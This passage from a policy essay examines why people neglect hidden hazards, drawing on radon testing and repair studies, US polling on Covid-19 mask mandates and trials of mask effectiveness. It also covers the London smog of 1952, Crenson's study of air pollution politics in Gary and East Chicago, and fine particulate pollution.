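The proportions differ where the ground gives off more radon. About 7 percent of Canadian homes exceed 200 Bq/m³. In Ontario, repairing every home above 200 would prevent an estimated 91 deaths a year, about 11 percent of the province's radon deaths. Repairing every home above 100 would prevent an estimated 233, or 28 percent. Even in Ontario, most radon deaths occur in homes that no government or health agency advises anyone to repair.

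### What governments leave to the householder

The US Indoor Radon Abatement Act of 1988 set a goal that indoor air should contain no more radon than outdoor air. A 2013 European Union directive requires every member state to have a national radon plan. Neither requires householders to act. *Co-Designing Communication* notes that such laws leave states and member countries to decide how much responsibility to accept, and Estonia, for example, only informs people about radon. Hevey and colleagues found that Belgium, Ireland, Slovenia and the UK advise owners of private homes to fix high levels but do not require it.

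One argument for leaving radon to householders is that the danger stays within the home, so people who accept it do so mainly for themselves. That is less convincing for children and tenants, who do not decide whether to make repairs.

Acting on advice is also much harder than it seems. *Radon Risk and Remediation* (Hevey, 2017) lists 17 steps between a public information campaign and a safer house, from noticing and believing the message to finding a contractor and testing again afterwards. If nine in ten people completed each step, about 17 percent would complete all of them.

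British experience has been worse. Gray and colleagues assumed, from past results, that 30 percent of households accept an invitation to test and 20 percent of those with a high reading make repairs. At those rates, in an area where 5 percent of homes exceed the action level, 333 invitations would lead to 100 tests, five high readings and one repair.

Many people who know about radon never test for it. Khan, Krewski and colleagues surveyed 557 residents of Ottawa and neighbouring Gatineau in 2018 for *Radon, an Invisible Killer in Canadian Homes*. Of these, 32 percent expressed concern about radon, 12 percent had tested their homes and 3 percent (about 17 people) had made repairs. Among tenants, 3 percent had tested and none had made repairs. Women and older people were more likely to say they intended to test, but men and younger adults were more likely to have tested.

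Even people who do test for radon can take a long time to do so. Irvine, Simms and colleagues studied 2,390 people who had tested and found that the average time between first hearing of radon and getting a result ranged from 6.8 to 25.5 months, depending on people's behaviour and attitudes.

### Experiments with better messages

The American researchers Neil Weinstein and Peter Sandman used radon to develop the precaution adoption process model, a theory of how people come to protect themselves. In the model, people are at first unaware of a hazard, then learn of it without giving it much thought, consider whether to act, and decide for or against. Those who decide to act then do so. People at different stages need different help. Someone who is undecided may need a reason to worry, while someone who has decided to test may only need an order form.

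In a 1998 experiment, Weinstein, Sandman and two colleagues sent householders videos that stressed the danger of radon, the ease of testing, or both. Among those who had not decided to test, 18.7 percent ordered a test kit after the combined video, compared with 5.1 percent in the control group.

More recent work applied the stages to repairs. *Use of Theory-Driven Report Back to Promote Lung Cancer Risk Reduction* describes a programme that telephoned householders with their results and advice suited to their stage. Among those with high radon, the average level fell from about 285 to 130 Bq/m³ in 15 months. But the full trial these households came from did not show the same result, and homes chosen for a high reading often have a lower one next time even without repairs.

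In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, Timmons and Lunn (2022) tested whether people in Ireland respond better to information about their own area. They showed 1,700 adults either the official radon map or one of 16 new versions. Some versions told people they lived in a high-risk area, while others said about 1 in 5 homes there were likely to have high radon. The numerical wording made people more worried and more willing to test. With the best combination of features, 54.3 percent said they were highly willing to test, compared with 31.5 percent of those who saw the official map.

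That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Only about 100 people saw each map, and Timmons and Lunn identified the best design from the same results. They also measured intentions to test rather than actual testing, and people who saw the best map were not significantly more likely to say they would pay the usual price of about €40.

A later trial counted actual orders. In March 2023, Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency wrote to 3,500 randomly chosen households in high-radon areas to offer a free test. Of those who received the agency's standard letter, 21.9 percent ordered one. The rate was 32.6 percent for a shorter letter that said a test had been "reserved" for the household, gave the 1-in-5 figure and set a deadline. When the short letter came with a radon map of the county and a redesigned envelope, the rate was 25.7 percent.

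Radon maps can also make some people less inclined to test their homes. *Do radon risk maps encourage residential testing behaviour* (Slavik, Chapman and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oregon, tested nine maps on 2,000 people in British Columbia. The design made little difference, according to ecancer, a cancer news and education site. Seeing any map raised intentions to test in medium-high and high-risk areas, but slightly lowered them among non-smokers in the lowest-risk areas.

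In *Strengthening radon surveillance in British Columbia*, some professionals who use the province's official radon map raised the same worry. One pointed out that even where few homes have high radon, people cannot tell from a map whether theirs is one of them. In the UK, 75 percent of radon-related lung cancers occur outside the areas that officials designate as "radon affected", so a map that reassures people outside those areas could discourage testing where most of these cancers occur.

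Hardly anyone responds to prompts to test for radon when they have to buy the kit. In an Ottawa trial of 15,043 households, some received postcards presenting a radon test as a routine part of keeping a healthy home. Those households bought seven kits and the control group bought one, according to LSE's *Do healthy home checklists nudge people to test their home for radon*. Printing and mailing cost about CA$416 per kit sold, several times the kit's price.

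### After a high reading

An accurate test removes much of the uncertainty about radon in a home, but a high reading does not always lead householders to act. Maier, Hayes and Munday (2023), in *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model*, recruited 1,566 homeowners in southeastern Ontario and asked for their views before they tested. Of the 1,046 who completed a test, 527 had readings above the World Health Organization's level of 100 Bq/m³, and the researchers surveyed them again and followed them for up to two years. Of the 370 who answered at least one follow-up survey, 176, or 48 percent, had acted to reduce their radon.

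That is far above the international rate of about one in five that Hevey reports. But these homeowners had volunteered, and some of those who dropped out were probably less interested in repairs.

After receiving their results, participants became less worried. The share who thought radon was likely to make someone in their household ill fell by 49 percentage points, and the share who thought repairs were too expensive rose by 29 points. Worry fell more among people with readings between 100 and 200 than among those with readings above 200.

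Some of this apparent denial may be sound reasoning. Before the test, the question was hypothetical, and people may have imagined a severe case. For a non-smoker at 150 Bq/m³, the chance of dying of lung cancer is still well under 1 percent, so it is reasonable to think illness unlikely.

The share who agreed that lowering the radon would reduce the chance of illness fell by 23 points. This change is harder to defend, because the scientific evidence for that statement was the same as before. Motivated reasoning could explain the fall, since these people had just learned that they might need to spend money on lowering the radon. Hevey describes research in which people judge a health warning more critically when it applies to them.

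The action level reassured some people. About a quarter of respondents to the second survey said their radon was too low to need fixing. One participant with a reading of 185 noted that this was below Canada's guideline and doubted the danger could be serious. Maier and colleagues suggest that Canada adopt the international level, which would remove the conflicting advice but still leave a level below which people feel safe.

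### Which explanations fit

People cannot see or smell radon, which helps to explain why they do not test for it. In the Ottawa survey, more residents expressed concern about dust (29 percent) and mould (27 percent) than about radon (20 percent). Radon's invisibility explains less about what people do after testing, because many do nothing about high levels even when they know the reading. Still, higher readings made repairs more likely in Ontario.

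People also have no one to blame for radon, which comes from the ground, and they tend to fear natural hazards less than industrial ones. Hevey reports that people felt more threatened when they read that radon "invades" homes than when they read that it "seeps" into them. It is doubtful that blame leads to action. *Contributions of the radonorm project to European and international radiation protection research* describes a Slovenian survey in which people thought radon riskier when it was called an indoor air pollutant, but were more willing to test and make repairs when it was called a naturally occurring gas.

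Cost is a more convincing explanation for why householders do not make repairs. In the four countries that Hevey and colleagues studied, repairs to a private home cost from €500 to more than €5,000. In Ontario, homeowners who did not reject the idea that repairs were too expensive had about half the odds of making them, after allowing for their radon level and other beliefs. Yet subsidies have had disappointing results. When Ireland offered free tests and grants for half the cost of repairs in a high-radon area, very few people took the grants. Cost cannot explain much of the reluctance to test, because fewer than 40 percent of residents in one high-radon area accepted a free kit.

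The evidence on whether concern about house prices deters radon repairs is mixed. Some Ontario participants wrote that radon equipment would put off buyers, but people who thought their home would lose value were not significantly less likely to make repairs. However, Maier and colleagues excluded anyone planning to sell within six months, the group with most reason to worry about price.

Neighbours' behaviour may also affect whether people test for radon. In one part of Ireland, investigators found a house with a radon level of about 49,000 Bq/m³, 245 times the national reference level. Residents later told researchers that they would not test because others in the community had not. The reading did not make radon a local concern, perhaps because nobody could see that it had hurt anyone.

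Ignoring a moderately high radon reading may be a sensible choice for people who have never smoked. Gray and colleagues estimated that finding and fixing high-radon homes cost more than £173,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) for people who had never smoked, but less than £14,000 for smokers. British health officials usually regard anything above £30,000 as poor value. Smokers who ignore the same reading take a much larger risk, and in Ontario, people in homes with a current smoker were less likely to complete a test.

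### Rules for builders and sellers

New houses avoid most of these difficulties, because a builder can lay a sealed membrane under the floor for about £100. In 2009, the UK required such measures only in areas with high radon. Gray and colleagues calculated that extending the requirement to every new home would cost £11,400 per quality-adjusted life year. Finding existing homes with high radon and persuading their owners to make repairs cost £36,800 per quality-adjusted life year in an area where 5 percent of homes exceed the action level. The membrane also lowers radon in ordinary houses, where most of the deaths occur. However, new homes take decades to replace old ones.

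A badly designed rule can waste money. In the parts of Britain with the most radon, builders had to install a membrane and underfloor ventilation to which the owner could later add a fan. But nobody had to measure the radon or fit the fan, so the ventilation raised costs while protecting people about as well as the membrane alone.

Compulsory testing when a house is sold would reach older homes and address owners' fear about prices. An owner who tests voluntarily may find a problem that puts off buyers. If every seller had to test, owners would gain nothing by avoiding a test beforehand.

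There is little direct evidence on whether the public would resist such rules. When Khan and colleagues asked residents who should deal with radon, 26 percent said individual owners, 21 percent said the government, and 25 percent said that owners and tenants should get a tax rebate. In longer interviews with 35 people from the same region, participants said public agencies should have the main responsibility for informing people and for encouraging or requiring action. One predicted that builders would not spend even $100 unless the law made them. Hevey and colleagues held small focus groups with residents who had high readings in Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia, and they list legal requirements among the things that would help.

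None of these groups represents a national electorate, and people facing a repair bill may answer differently from people discussing a principle. Someone who ignores a letter about radon and never orders a free test kit might not object to a rule that adds a £100 membrane to the price of a new house. But that indifference also gives legislators little to gain by proposing such a rule.

By January 2026, every EU member state had adopted a national radon plan, though Ritchie and colleagues note that the plans are at different stages of implementation. Sweden and Finland allow homeowners to deduct repair costs from their taxes, and the Czech Republic helps pay for repairs to public buildings with radon levels above 300 Bq/m³. The new edition of the European cancer code is the first to include recommendations for governments. On radon, it recommends more testing, better training, financial support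 for repairs, enforcement of existing safety standards, and EU regulation of radon from building materials. It does not recommend compulsory testing or repairs in private homes, and it still advises individuals to check a local radon map first.

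## Mask mandates: how support moved with infections and party

Radon mainly harms the household that ignores it, but people with Covid-19 can infect others, often before they notice symptoms or without ever having any. Many governments therefore required masks in public between 2020 and 2022. U.S. pollsters asked about these rules every few weeks, so their results show how support changed as infections rose and fell.

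### Why masks are a hard case

A mask mandate requires everyone to wear a mask because a few people who feel well are infectious, and nobody can see who they are. The wearer bears the discomfort, while much of the benefit goes to others, although the mask may also filter the air the wearer breathes in.

People might want a rule that they would not follow voluntarily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would pay $5 to avoid the nuisance of wearing a mask for a week. Wearing it cuts that person's own expected loss from infection by $2 and other people's by a total of $6. Someone who wears a mask while nobody else does is $3 worse off. If everyone wears one, each person gains $2 from their own mask and an average of $6 from other people's, so each is $3 better off after subtracting the $5 nuisance.

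Suppose infections fall by nine-tenths. The benefit of universal masking falls from $8 to 80 cents per person, while the nuisance still costs $5, so the same person can reasonably favour a mandate in January and oppose it in April. Falling support for masks may therefore mean only that the danger has shrunk, unlike falling support for a levee, which may mean that people have forgotten the last flood.

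### Whether masks work

The World Health Organization did not recommend masks for the public until June 2020, citing a lack of randomised trials in the community and a worry that masks would make people careless. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, addressed both points in a trial covering 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. They paired similar villages and chose one from each pair at random. In the chosen villages, staff gave out free masks, explained their value and reminded people in markets and mosques to wear them, while local leaders set an example.

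Over eight weeks, observers saw 42.3 percent of people wearing masks properly in the villages with masks, compared with 13.3 percent in the comparison villages. People in the villages with masks kept their distance slightly more often, so masks did not make them careless. Staff asked residents about symptoms and tested the blood of those who reported any and consented. The share with both symptoms and antibodies was 0.76 percent in the comparison villages and 0.68 percent in the villages with masks. After statistical adjustment, the reduction was about 9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 18 percent to zero. Surgical masks reduced cases by 11 percent overall and by 35 percent among people aged 60 and over, while the result for cloth masks was inconclusive.

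In the trial, persuading 29 more people in every 100 to wear a mask cut cases by 9 percent. If the effect grew in proportion, raising mask-wearing from 13 to 100 percent would cut cases by about 27 percent, but the trial could not test this.

Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found a weakness in the Bangladesh data. The villages with masks had 1,086 cases, only 20 fewer than the 1,106 in the comparison villages. The rates differed mainly because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the villages with masks and 156,938 in the others. Staff knew during enrollment which villages were getting masks and may have tried harder there. Chikina and colleagues concluded that the data are consistent with a modest effect or none.

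Uneven enrolment probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the comparison villages' rate, the 13,559 extra people would have included about 96 cases, and enrolment could account for the whole difference only if almost none of them were cases. Chance is harder to rule out, because the difference in infection rates was not statistically significant in the re-analysis.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled randomised trials of surgical masks in a wider review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023). Across six trials that confirmed infections in a laboratory, people in the mask groups were infected 1.01 times as often as those in the comparison groups. The confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.42, so the trials could not exclude a 28 percent reduction or a 42 percent increase. The reviewers wrote that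 low adherence and a high risk of bias prevented firm conclusions.

Many commentators said Cochrane's review showed that masks don't work. Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called this misleading in a 2023 Cochrane statement. The trials tested programmes that encouraged people to wear masks, she wrote, and many people in those programmes did not wear them. Cochrane asked the reviewers to reword their summary but dropped the request in June 2024, after deciding the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity.

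The dispute is partly about what should count as evidence for a public rule. The American physician Vinay Prasad, in *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks*, holds policies to the same standard as drugs and finds no good randomised evidence for masks in the community. Researchers writing in The Conversation pooled trials but also considered laboratory studies of how infections travel through the air, and concluded that masks work. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* (2026) criticised reviews of masks for excluding observational evidence and for combining studies of different designs.

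The results of a newer trial in Norway were consistent with both views. Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues (2024), in *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces*, asked some adults to wear surgical masks in public for 14 days and others not to. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*, 9 percent of the mask group and 12 percent of the other group developed symptoms of a respiratory infection. About 31 people would have to wear masks for two weeks to prevent one such illness, which is another example of the prevention paradox. The trial found no significant effect on Covid-19, but too few participants caught it to tell whether masks prevented it. Participants reported their own symptoms, and BMJ Group (2024) notes that wearing a mask may have led people in the mask group to avoid public places.

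Surgical masks probably reduce infections modestly when enough people wear them, but the trials do not prove it, so people who doubted the benefit of a mandate may still have taken the virus seriously.

### How American support rose and fell

The two longest series of polls used different questions. Monmouth University (2022) asked by telephone about "instituting, or reinstituting, face mask and social distancing guidelines" in the respondent's state. Ipsos (2022), polling online for the news site Axios, asked about a state or local government "requiring masks to be worn in all public places". The table also shows two measures of worry and the share of people who said they lived under such a requirement.

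| | Monmouth: support guidelines | Monmouth: very concerned about serious illness in family | Ipsos: support requirement | Ipsos: see normal life as a large or moderate risk | Ipsos: live under a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 63% | 45% | 65% | 56% | 43% |
| December 2021 | 55% | 30% | 64% | 52% | 39% |
| January 2022 | 52% | 38% | 67% | 58% | 43% |
| March 2022 | 34% | 23% | 50% | 33% | 27% |
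| April 2022 | not asked | not asked | 44% | 35% | 15% |
| May 2022 | not asked | not asked | 42% | 36% | 12% |

Support for mask mandates generally rose and fell with infections. In Monmouth University's polls, it rose from 52 percent in July 2021 to 63 percent in September as the Delta variant spread (Monmouth University, 2021). In Ipsos polls, it peaked at 67 percent in January 2022, during the Omicron wave, and fell 17 points over the next two months.

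The two series differ on Omicron, however. Support in Monmouth University's polls fell slightly between December and January, even though more people were very concerned. In the same week of March 2022, 50 percent supported a requirement in the Ipsos poll but only 34 percent supported guidelines in the Monmouth poll, although a guideline sounds milder. Monmouth's question may have drawn less support because it included distancing, or because the word "reinstituting" reminded people that the rules had ended.

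Strength of feeling changed faster than overall support. In January 2022, 42 percent of the Ipsos sample strongly supported a mask requirement and 18 percent strongly opposed it. By the end of February, 51 percent still supported it, but only 24 percent did so strongly, while 30 percent strongly opposed it. A governor considering which voters might punish or reward the decision would have had reason to drop the rule before most people opposed it.

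### When support outlasted worry

Other polls found that support fell much less than worry did. AP-NORC's *Declines in COVID concerns and mask mandate support* (2022) reports a February survey by the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The share of respondents who were extremely or very worried that they or a relative would be infected had dropped from 36 to 24 percent since the Omicron peak. Half still favoured requiring masks around other people outside the home, and 28 percent were opposed. Support was only five points lower than in August 2021, though well below the 75 percent of December 2020.

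Ipsos found the same level of support a week later, but 48 percent opposition. Opposition probably differed between the polls because Ipsos offered no middle option, while about a fifth of AP-NORC's respondents took neither side. Much of the apparent opposition to mandates may therefore have been indifference.

By April, worry had fallen to 20 percent, but 56 percent still favoured requiring masks on planes, trains and buses, according to AP-NORC's *Support for mask requirements in public persists* (2022). A separate Ipsos (2022) poll for Reuters that month found 65 percent support for masks on public transport, 21 points higher than support for a requirement in all public places in the poll for Axios. People seem to have stopped supporting the broadest rule first and continued supporting the rule for the place that worried them most. In April, 21 percent of the Axios sample called travelling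 by plane or mass transit a large risk, compared with 7 percent for eating in a restaurant.

### Party, deaths and fatigue

A single poll cannot show why some people support a mandate and others do not, because party, perceived risk, trust in science and place of residence tend to be correlated. Studies that followed the same people, or took repeated measurements over many months, separate these influences better.

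Local infections affected how dangerous people thought the virus was. Johnson, Mayorga and Kim (2023), in *Americans' COVID-19 risk perceptions and risk perception predictors changed over time*, surveyed a panel of American adults six times between February 2020 and April 2021, starting with 2,004 people. They used county records to determine whether cases near each respondent had been rising faster or more slowly in the previous week. This local trend was one of the main influences on how each person's sense of risk changed, along with how immediate the threat seemed and how much people thought they knew about transmission. Because cases rose throughout the study, it cannot show how quickly fear subsides after a wave. The analysis also left out political ideology.

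Party made a lasting difference to support for masks. A Johns Hopkins team interviewed the same 1,222 adults in April, July and November 2020. In November, 89 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans supported mask wearing, according to Medical Xpress' *Surveys find strong support for COVID mitigation measures over time* (2021). The gap by trust in science was wider, with support at 89 percent among people who trusted science a lot and 55 percent among those who trusted it little or not at all. Party and trust overlap, but trust does not fully account for the party difference. *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization* controlled for 12 other factors, including trust in science and knowledge of Covid-19, and still found that Republicans saw less risk and were less willing to support restrictions.

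In that study, party had no significant effect on whether people intended to wear a mask themselves, so it may matter more for what people want the government to require than for what they do. But in a July 2020 poll cited in *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy*, 86 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans said they wore a mask every time they left home and might meet others.

If nearby deaths had been causing the party gap, it should have narrowed during the summer of 2020. In the first months of the pandemic, death rates were lower in states with Republican governors, which gave people there some reason to worry less, but that pattern reversed in June and July. In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) found that the gap persisted, even among people at higher risk of dying. They used smartphone location data and 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February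 2021. Party also influenced state policy more than the severity of the outbreak did, according to research summarised in *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy*.

Knowing a victim did not keep support up either. The share of the Ipsos sample who knew someone who had died of Covid-19 rose from 42 percent in January 2022 to 48 percent in March, while support for mandates fell by 17 points.

Fatigue was widespread but does not explain the party gap. In a December 2021 Monmouth University poll, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats said they felt at least a little worn out by the changes to their daily lives. Support also did not decline steadily, as it would have if people had simply been losing patience. It rose again with Delta, and in the Johns Hopkins panel, support for social distancing fell mostly between April and July 2020 and then levelled off.

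Fatigue may have contributed to the longer decline in support for mandates in AP-NORC's polls, from 75 percent in December 2020 to 50 percent in February 2022. But vaccines arrived during that period, and vaccinated people had good reason to think mandates less necessary. By August 2021, 70 percent of adults told Ipsos they had received a vaccine. Personal danger cannot fully explain support, however, because vaccinated people were more likely than unvaccinated people to support mandates and about twice as likely to worry about infection.

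Polls from spring 2022 show that support for mask mandates did not always rise with infections. Between April and May, the share of Americans who thought cases were increasing in their state rose from 14 to 36 percent, but support for a mask requirement slipped from 44 to 42 percent. Only 10 percent thought deaths were increasing, so people may have been responding to deaths rather than infections.

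Party had a larger and steadier effect on support than local deaths did. National support rose and fell by 10 or 20 points with the waves of infection. It is harder to say how much of the long decline was due to fatigue and how much to vaccines, because none of these studies followed the same people through both 2021 and 2022.

### People preferred the rule they had

Living under a rule may make people support it. In February 2022, YouGov asked 1,500 American adults about Covid-19 restrictions in general, not just masks. Nearly two-thirds of those living without restrictions thought there should be none, including 30 percent of Democrats. Among those living with restrictions, 46 percent said that lifting them now would be too soon, 26 percent said it would be the right time and 17 percent said it would not be soon enough. Even among Republicans living with restrictions, only 37 percent said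 it would not be soon enough.

Some of this pattern exists because states with cautious voters were more likely to keep restrictions. But this doesn't easily explain why 30 percent of Democrats in places without restrictions wanted none, or why most Republicans living under restrictions did not complain that the restrictions had lasted too long.

The order of events in early 2022 also suggests that rules influence opinion. Governors of mostly Democratic states began to end mask requirements in early February, when 62 percent of the Ipsos sample supported a requirement. Three weeks later, support was 51 percent, and the share living under a requirement had fallen from 46 to 36 percent. Infections were falling too, so these figures cannot prove that lifting the rules reduced support for them. And YouGov found little change in support for indoor mandates between December (54 percent) and mid-February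 (52 percent).

In some states, most people disagreed with their state's mask rules. In late January 2022, researchers from Northeastern, Harvard, Northwestern and Rutgers universities surveyed nearly 23,000 people, and 69 percent wanted masks to remain compulsory indoors. Northeastern University's *Is indoor mask-wearing still popular?* reports support of at least 69 percent in Florida, Georgia and Texas, all of which had banned mask requirements. The Omicron wave, which was only just subsiding, probably raised these figures. Still, majorities that large make it difficult to argue that those states banned mandates because the public demanded it.

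The political scientist David Lazer, who worked on the survey, suggested that Democrats feared becoming "the killjoy party" before November's congressional elections. He also thought Republicans ran a risk by opposing mandates that most people wanted. That risk was limited if opponents of masks cared more about the issue than supporters did, and the Ipsos figures suggest that this had begun to happen by the end of February.

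Mandates could also change behaviour where the public was sceptical. *Mask images on Twitter increase during COVID-19 mandates, especially in Republican counties* counted how many people posted pictures of masks each week in the spring and summer of 2020. The number rose under mandates, and it rose most in Republican counties. Online pictures are an imperfect measure of mask-wearing in shops, but they do not depend on self-reports.

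### Bangladesh: a mandate without enforcement

Bangladesh shows that a mandate and good intentions may achieve little by themselves. The government strongly recommended masks from early April 2020. In a telephone survey that month, more than 80 percent of respondents said they wore a mask and 97 percent said they owned one. In late May, the government made masks compulsory and threatened fines, but hardly anyone enforced the rule, especially in the countryside.

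Abaluck and colleagues sent observers to 1,441 places across the country. Between 21 and 25 May, 51 percent of the roughly 152,000 people they saw were wearing a mask. The observers returned to the same places between 19 and 22 June, after the rule had come into force, and found 26 percent wearing one, some of them improperly.

The gap between what people said and what they did was even wider in rural Kenya. In August 2020, 88 percent of people there claimed to wear masks in public, but observers found that 10 percent did. American polls on mask-wearing also relied on people's own accounts, which can exaggerate compliance. Some of the support people expressed for mandates may have been exaggerated too.

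Officials could raise mask-wearing without fines. In the Bangladesh trial, having someone stop people in the street and remind them to wear a mask seems to have accounted for about 65 percent of the increase. That estimate is less certain than the trial's main results because it comes from comparing the main trial with an earlier pilot that had no reminders. Text messages, spoken promises to wear a mask and rewards for village leaders made no detectable difference, although most of the policymakers and health experts whom the researchers asked had predicted that they would. Three to four months later, mask-wearing had declined but was still 10 percentage points higher in the villages that had taken part.

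### What outlasted the emergency

Legal limits on American mask mandates took effect before public opinion turned against the mandates. On 18 April 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down the national mask requirement on planes and public transport, which majorities in both the AP-NORC and Reuters polls supported. In Florida, Georgia and Texas, the bans already prevented officials from imposing a requirement that most residents had supported in polls.

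By May 2022, 12 percent of Americans said their state or local government required masks in all public places, down from 43 percent in January. Just 9 percent of the Ipsos sample thought the country should increase mask mandates and vaccine requirements, while 27 percent wanted no coronavirus rules at all. The largest group, 40 percent, favoured opening up with some precautions.

In the same poll, 72 percent still said they would be likely to wear a mask outside the home if cases increased again in their area, although the evidence from Bangladesh and Kenya is a reason to discount that figure. In March, half of respondents to a Monmouth University poll had wanted the government to keep adjusting its guidelines and mandates as new variants appeared, while 34 percent wanted none. Among Democrats, 82 percent wanted the government to keep adjusting the rules, while 67 percent of Republicans wanted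 to end them all.

A flexible policy of that kind needs officials who can impose a rule quickly and lift it when infections fall. A state ban on mask requirements stays in force during the next wave, so officials who wanted a mandate would first have to persuade legislators or a court to remove the ban. By then, many of the infections a mandate could have prevented might already have happened.

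## Air pollution: from black smoke to unseen particles

In December 1952, a smoky fog killed thousands of people in London within days. Londoners had no daily counts of cases and deaths like those Americans could follow during Covid-19, and hardly anyone noticed the deaths until statisticians counted the death certificates. Britain has since got rid of most of that black smoke, and health agencies now worry most about particles too small to see. This makes it possible to compare how governments treated pollution that everyone could see with how they treat pollution that only instruments detect.

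### Counting the dead in London

Dense fog formed over London early on Friday 5 December 1952 and lasted until the following Tuesday, trapping the smoke from coal fires. In *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, Logan estimated the toll from weekly death registrations. Greater London registered 2,062 deaths in the week ending 6 December, 4,703 the next week and 3,138 the week after. If the first week was normal, the next two had 3,717 extra deaths. Compared with the same weeks in the previous five years, they had 4,075 extra. Logan put the toll at about 4,000. In central London, weekly deaths from bronchitis rose from 76 to 704.

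The newspapers largely missed the deaths. *The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) records the memories of people who lived through the smog. One of them, Roy Parker, then a student and later a professor of social policy, recalled that the press covered the disruption to transport, cancelled sport, a supposed rise in street crime and the death of prize cattle at an agricultural show. Six weeks after the smog, London's chief medical officer put the extra deaths at 445. The figure of 4,000 came out after ten weeks.

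Parker's father drove a steam locomotive and spent that weekend gasping for breath, yet Parker did not connect his father's illness with the smog. Londoners were used to fog, and all the men in the family had bad chests. As Parker put it, there were no bodies in the street. The deaths were not visible as the smog was, because the victims died at home or in hospital, often of illnesses that killed people every winter, and made up about one in 2,100 of the population.

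Later estimates are about three times as high. Greater London had over 13,500 more deaths than normal between December 1952 and March 1953, and the government attributed those after 20 December to influenza. But at one general practice in London, 6 percent of patients caught influenza that winter, and about 0.2 percent of influenza patients there died over the years. Applied to 8.6 million people, those rates imply about 1,000 influenza deaths, and less favourable assumptions raise the figure to only 1,400. That leaves about 12,000 deaths, the estimate the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used on the fiftieth anniversary. This estimate is less certain than Logan's because it covers a whole winter, when other things may have raised the death rate. Still, influenza could explain most of the later deaths only if it had infected four times as many people and killed twice as large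 a share of them.

### Why the government waited

Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible, was in no hurry to act. In January 1953, he told Parliament that there were an "enormous number of broad economic considerations" to take into account (Hansard, 1953), and he resisted calls for an inquiry until May.

Parker gave several reasons for the delay. Only one civil servant in Macmillan's ministry handled air pollution, and Macmillan was preoccupied with an election promise to build 300,000 houses. About 12 million fireplaces could not burn smokeless fuel, which was also in short supply, and some 20,000 steam locomotives burned poor coal. The Conservatives feared that voters would resent interference with their fires. Officials also hoped that no similar smog would occur for some years, by which time nuclear power and new trains might have solved the problem.

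A flood on the east coast at the end of January 1953 provoked a much stronger response than the smog had. The government took drastic measures, and the public raised money for the relatives of the 307 dead and missing. The Spectator (1953) complained that nobody had thought of doing the same for the relatives of the smog's victims, though the smog had more than ten times as many victims as the flood.

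In Parker's view, Macmillan eventually agreed to an inquiry because influential Conservative MPs wanted Britain to depend less on coal, partly to weaken the miners' union, and because ministers feared another smog the following winter. The inquiry committee, led by the engineer Sir Hugh Beaver, published an interim report almost exactly a year after the smog. In its final report, the committee recommended a Clean Air Act and warned that cleaning the air might take 15 years.

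Parliament passed the Act in 1956. According to the Met Office's *The Great Smog of 1952*, it banned black smoke and, with a second Act in 1968, required urban households and factories to convert to smokeless fuel. People had time to adapt, and a fog in 1962 still killed 750 Londoners. The law put costs on millions of coal-burning households, so it does not fit the entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's table, where a few firms pay. The Conservatives' fear of angering those households also looks exaggerated, since the party won a larger majority in 1959.

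Logan found four earlier London fogs that had caused a sudden rise in deaths, including one in 1948 that killed about 300 people, but none led to a law like the 1956 Act. The death count in 1953 gave campaigners a figure they had lacked, though it might not have been enough without the politics of coal. From the late 1950s, governments deliberately played down the danger of air pollution and blamed smoking instead, according to research by Virginia Berridge described in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Fear of political embarrassment led to government cover up* (2002).

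### Gary and East Chicago

The American political scientist Matthew Crenson thought that inaction on pollution had more to do with power than with what people noticed. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), he compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

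The smoke was visible in both cities. The difference, Crenson argued, was that US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and a strong party organisation ran the city's politics. East Chicago had several steel companies and no comparable party organisation. US Steel did little open lobbying in Gary. Its executives tended to agree that the smoke was a problem without saying what they would do about it, and local politicians guessed how the company might react and left the subject alone. Crenson also found, from interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where people believed industry was powerful.

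In Gary, the company's reputation was enough to keep a rule from being proposed for years. This goes further than Olson's account of lobbying, in which a company has to spend money to defeat a rule.

Critics can reply that Gary's residents may have known about the smoke and accepted it because they feared losing their jobs, in which case the city's inaction reflected what they wanted. The residents' silence alone doesn't show whether this was so. Two cities can also differ in ways that a researcher misses, although the interviews in the other 49 cities make a coincidence less likely.

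Even if Crenson was wrong about the cause, the 13-year gap shows that visible smoke is not enough to produce a rule. But the comparison does not rule out that visibility matters, because the smoke was equally visible in both places. London fits Crenson's account quite well, since an argument about the power of the miners' union helped bring about the inquiry.

### Particles too small to see

Fine particulate matter, or PM2.5, consists of particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, roughly a thirtieth the width of a human hair. They come from burning fuel and from gases that react in the air. High concentrations scatter enough light to cause haze, but the sky can look clear at the levels common in American and European cities.

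The nose and throat catch many larger particles, but fine particles reach the deepest parts of the lungs, and the smallest can pass into the blood. Fine particles cause inflammation and contribute to heart attacks, strokes and lung disease. Because doctors cannot tell whether polluted air caused a particular death from these conditions, the World Health Organization's estimate of about seven million deaths a year from air pollution comes from statistics rather than death certificates.

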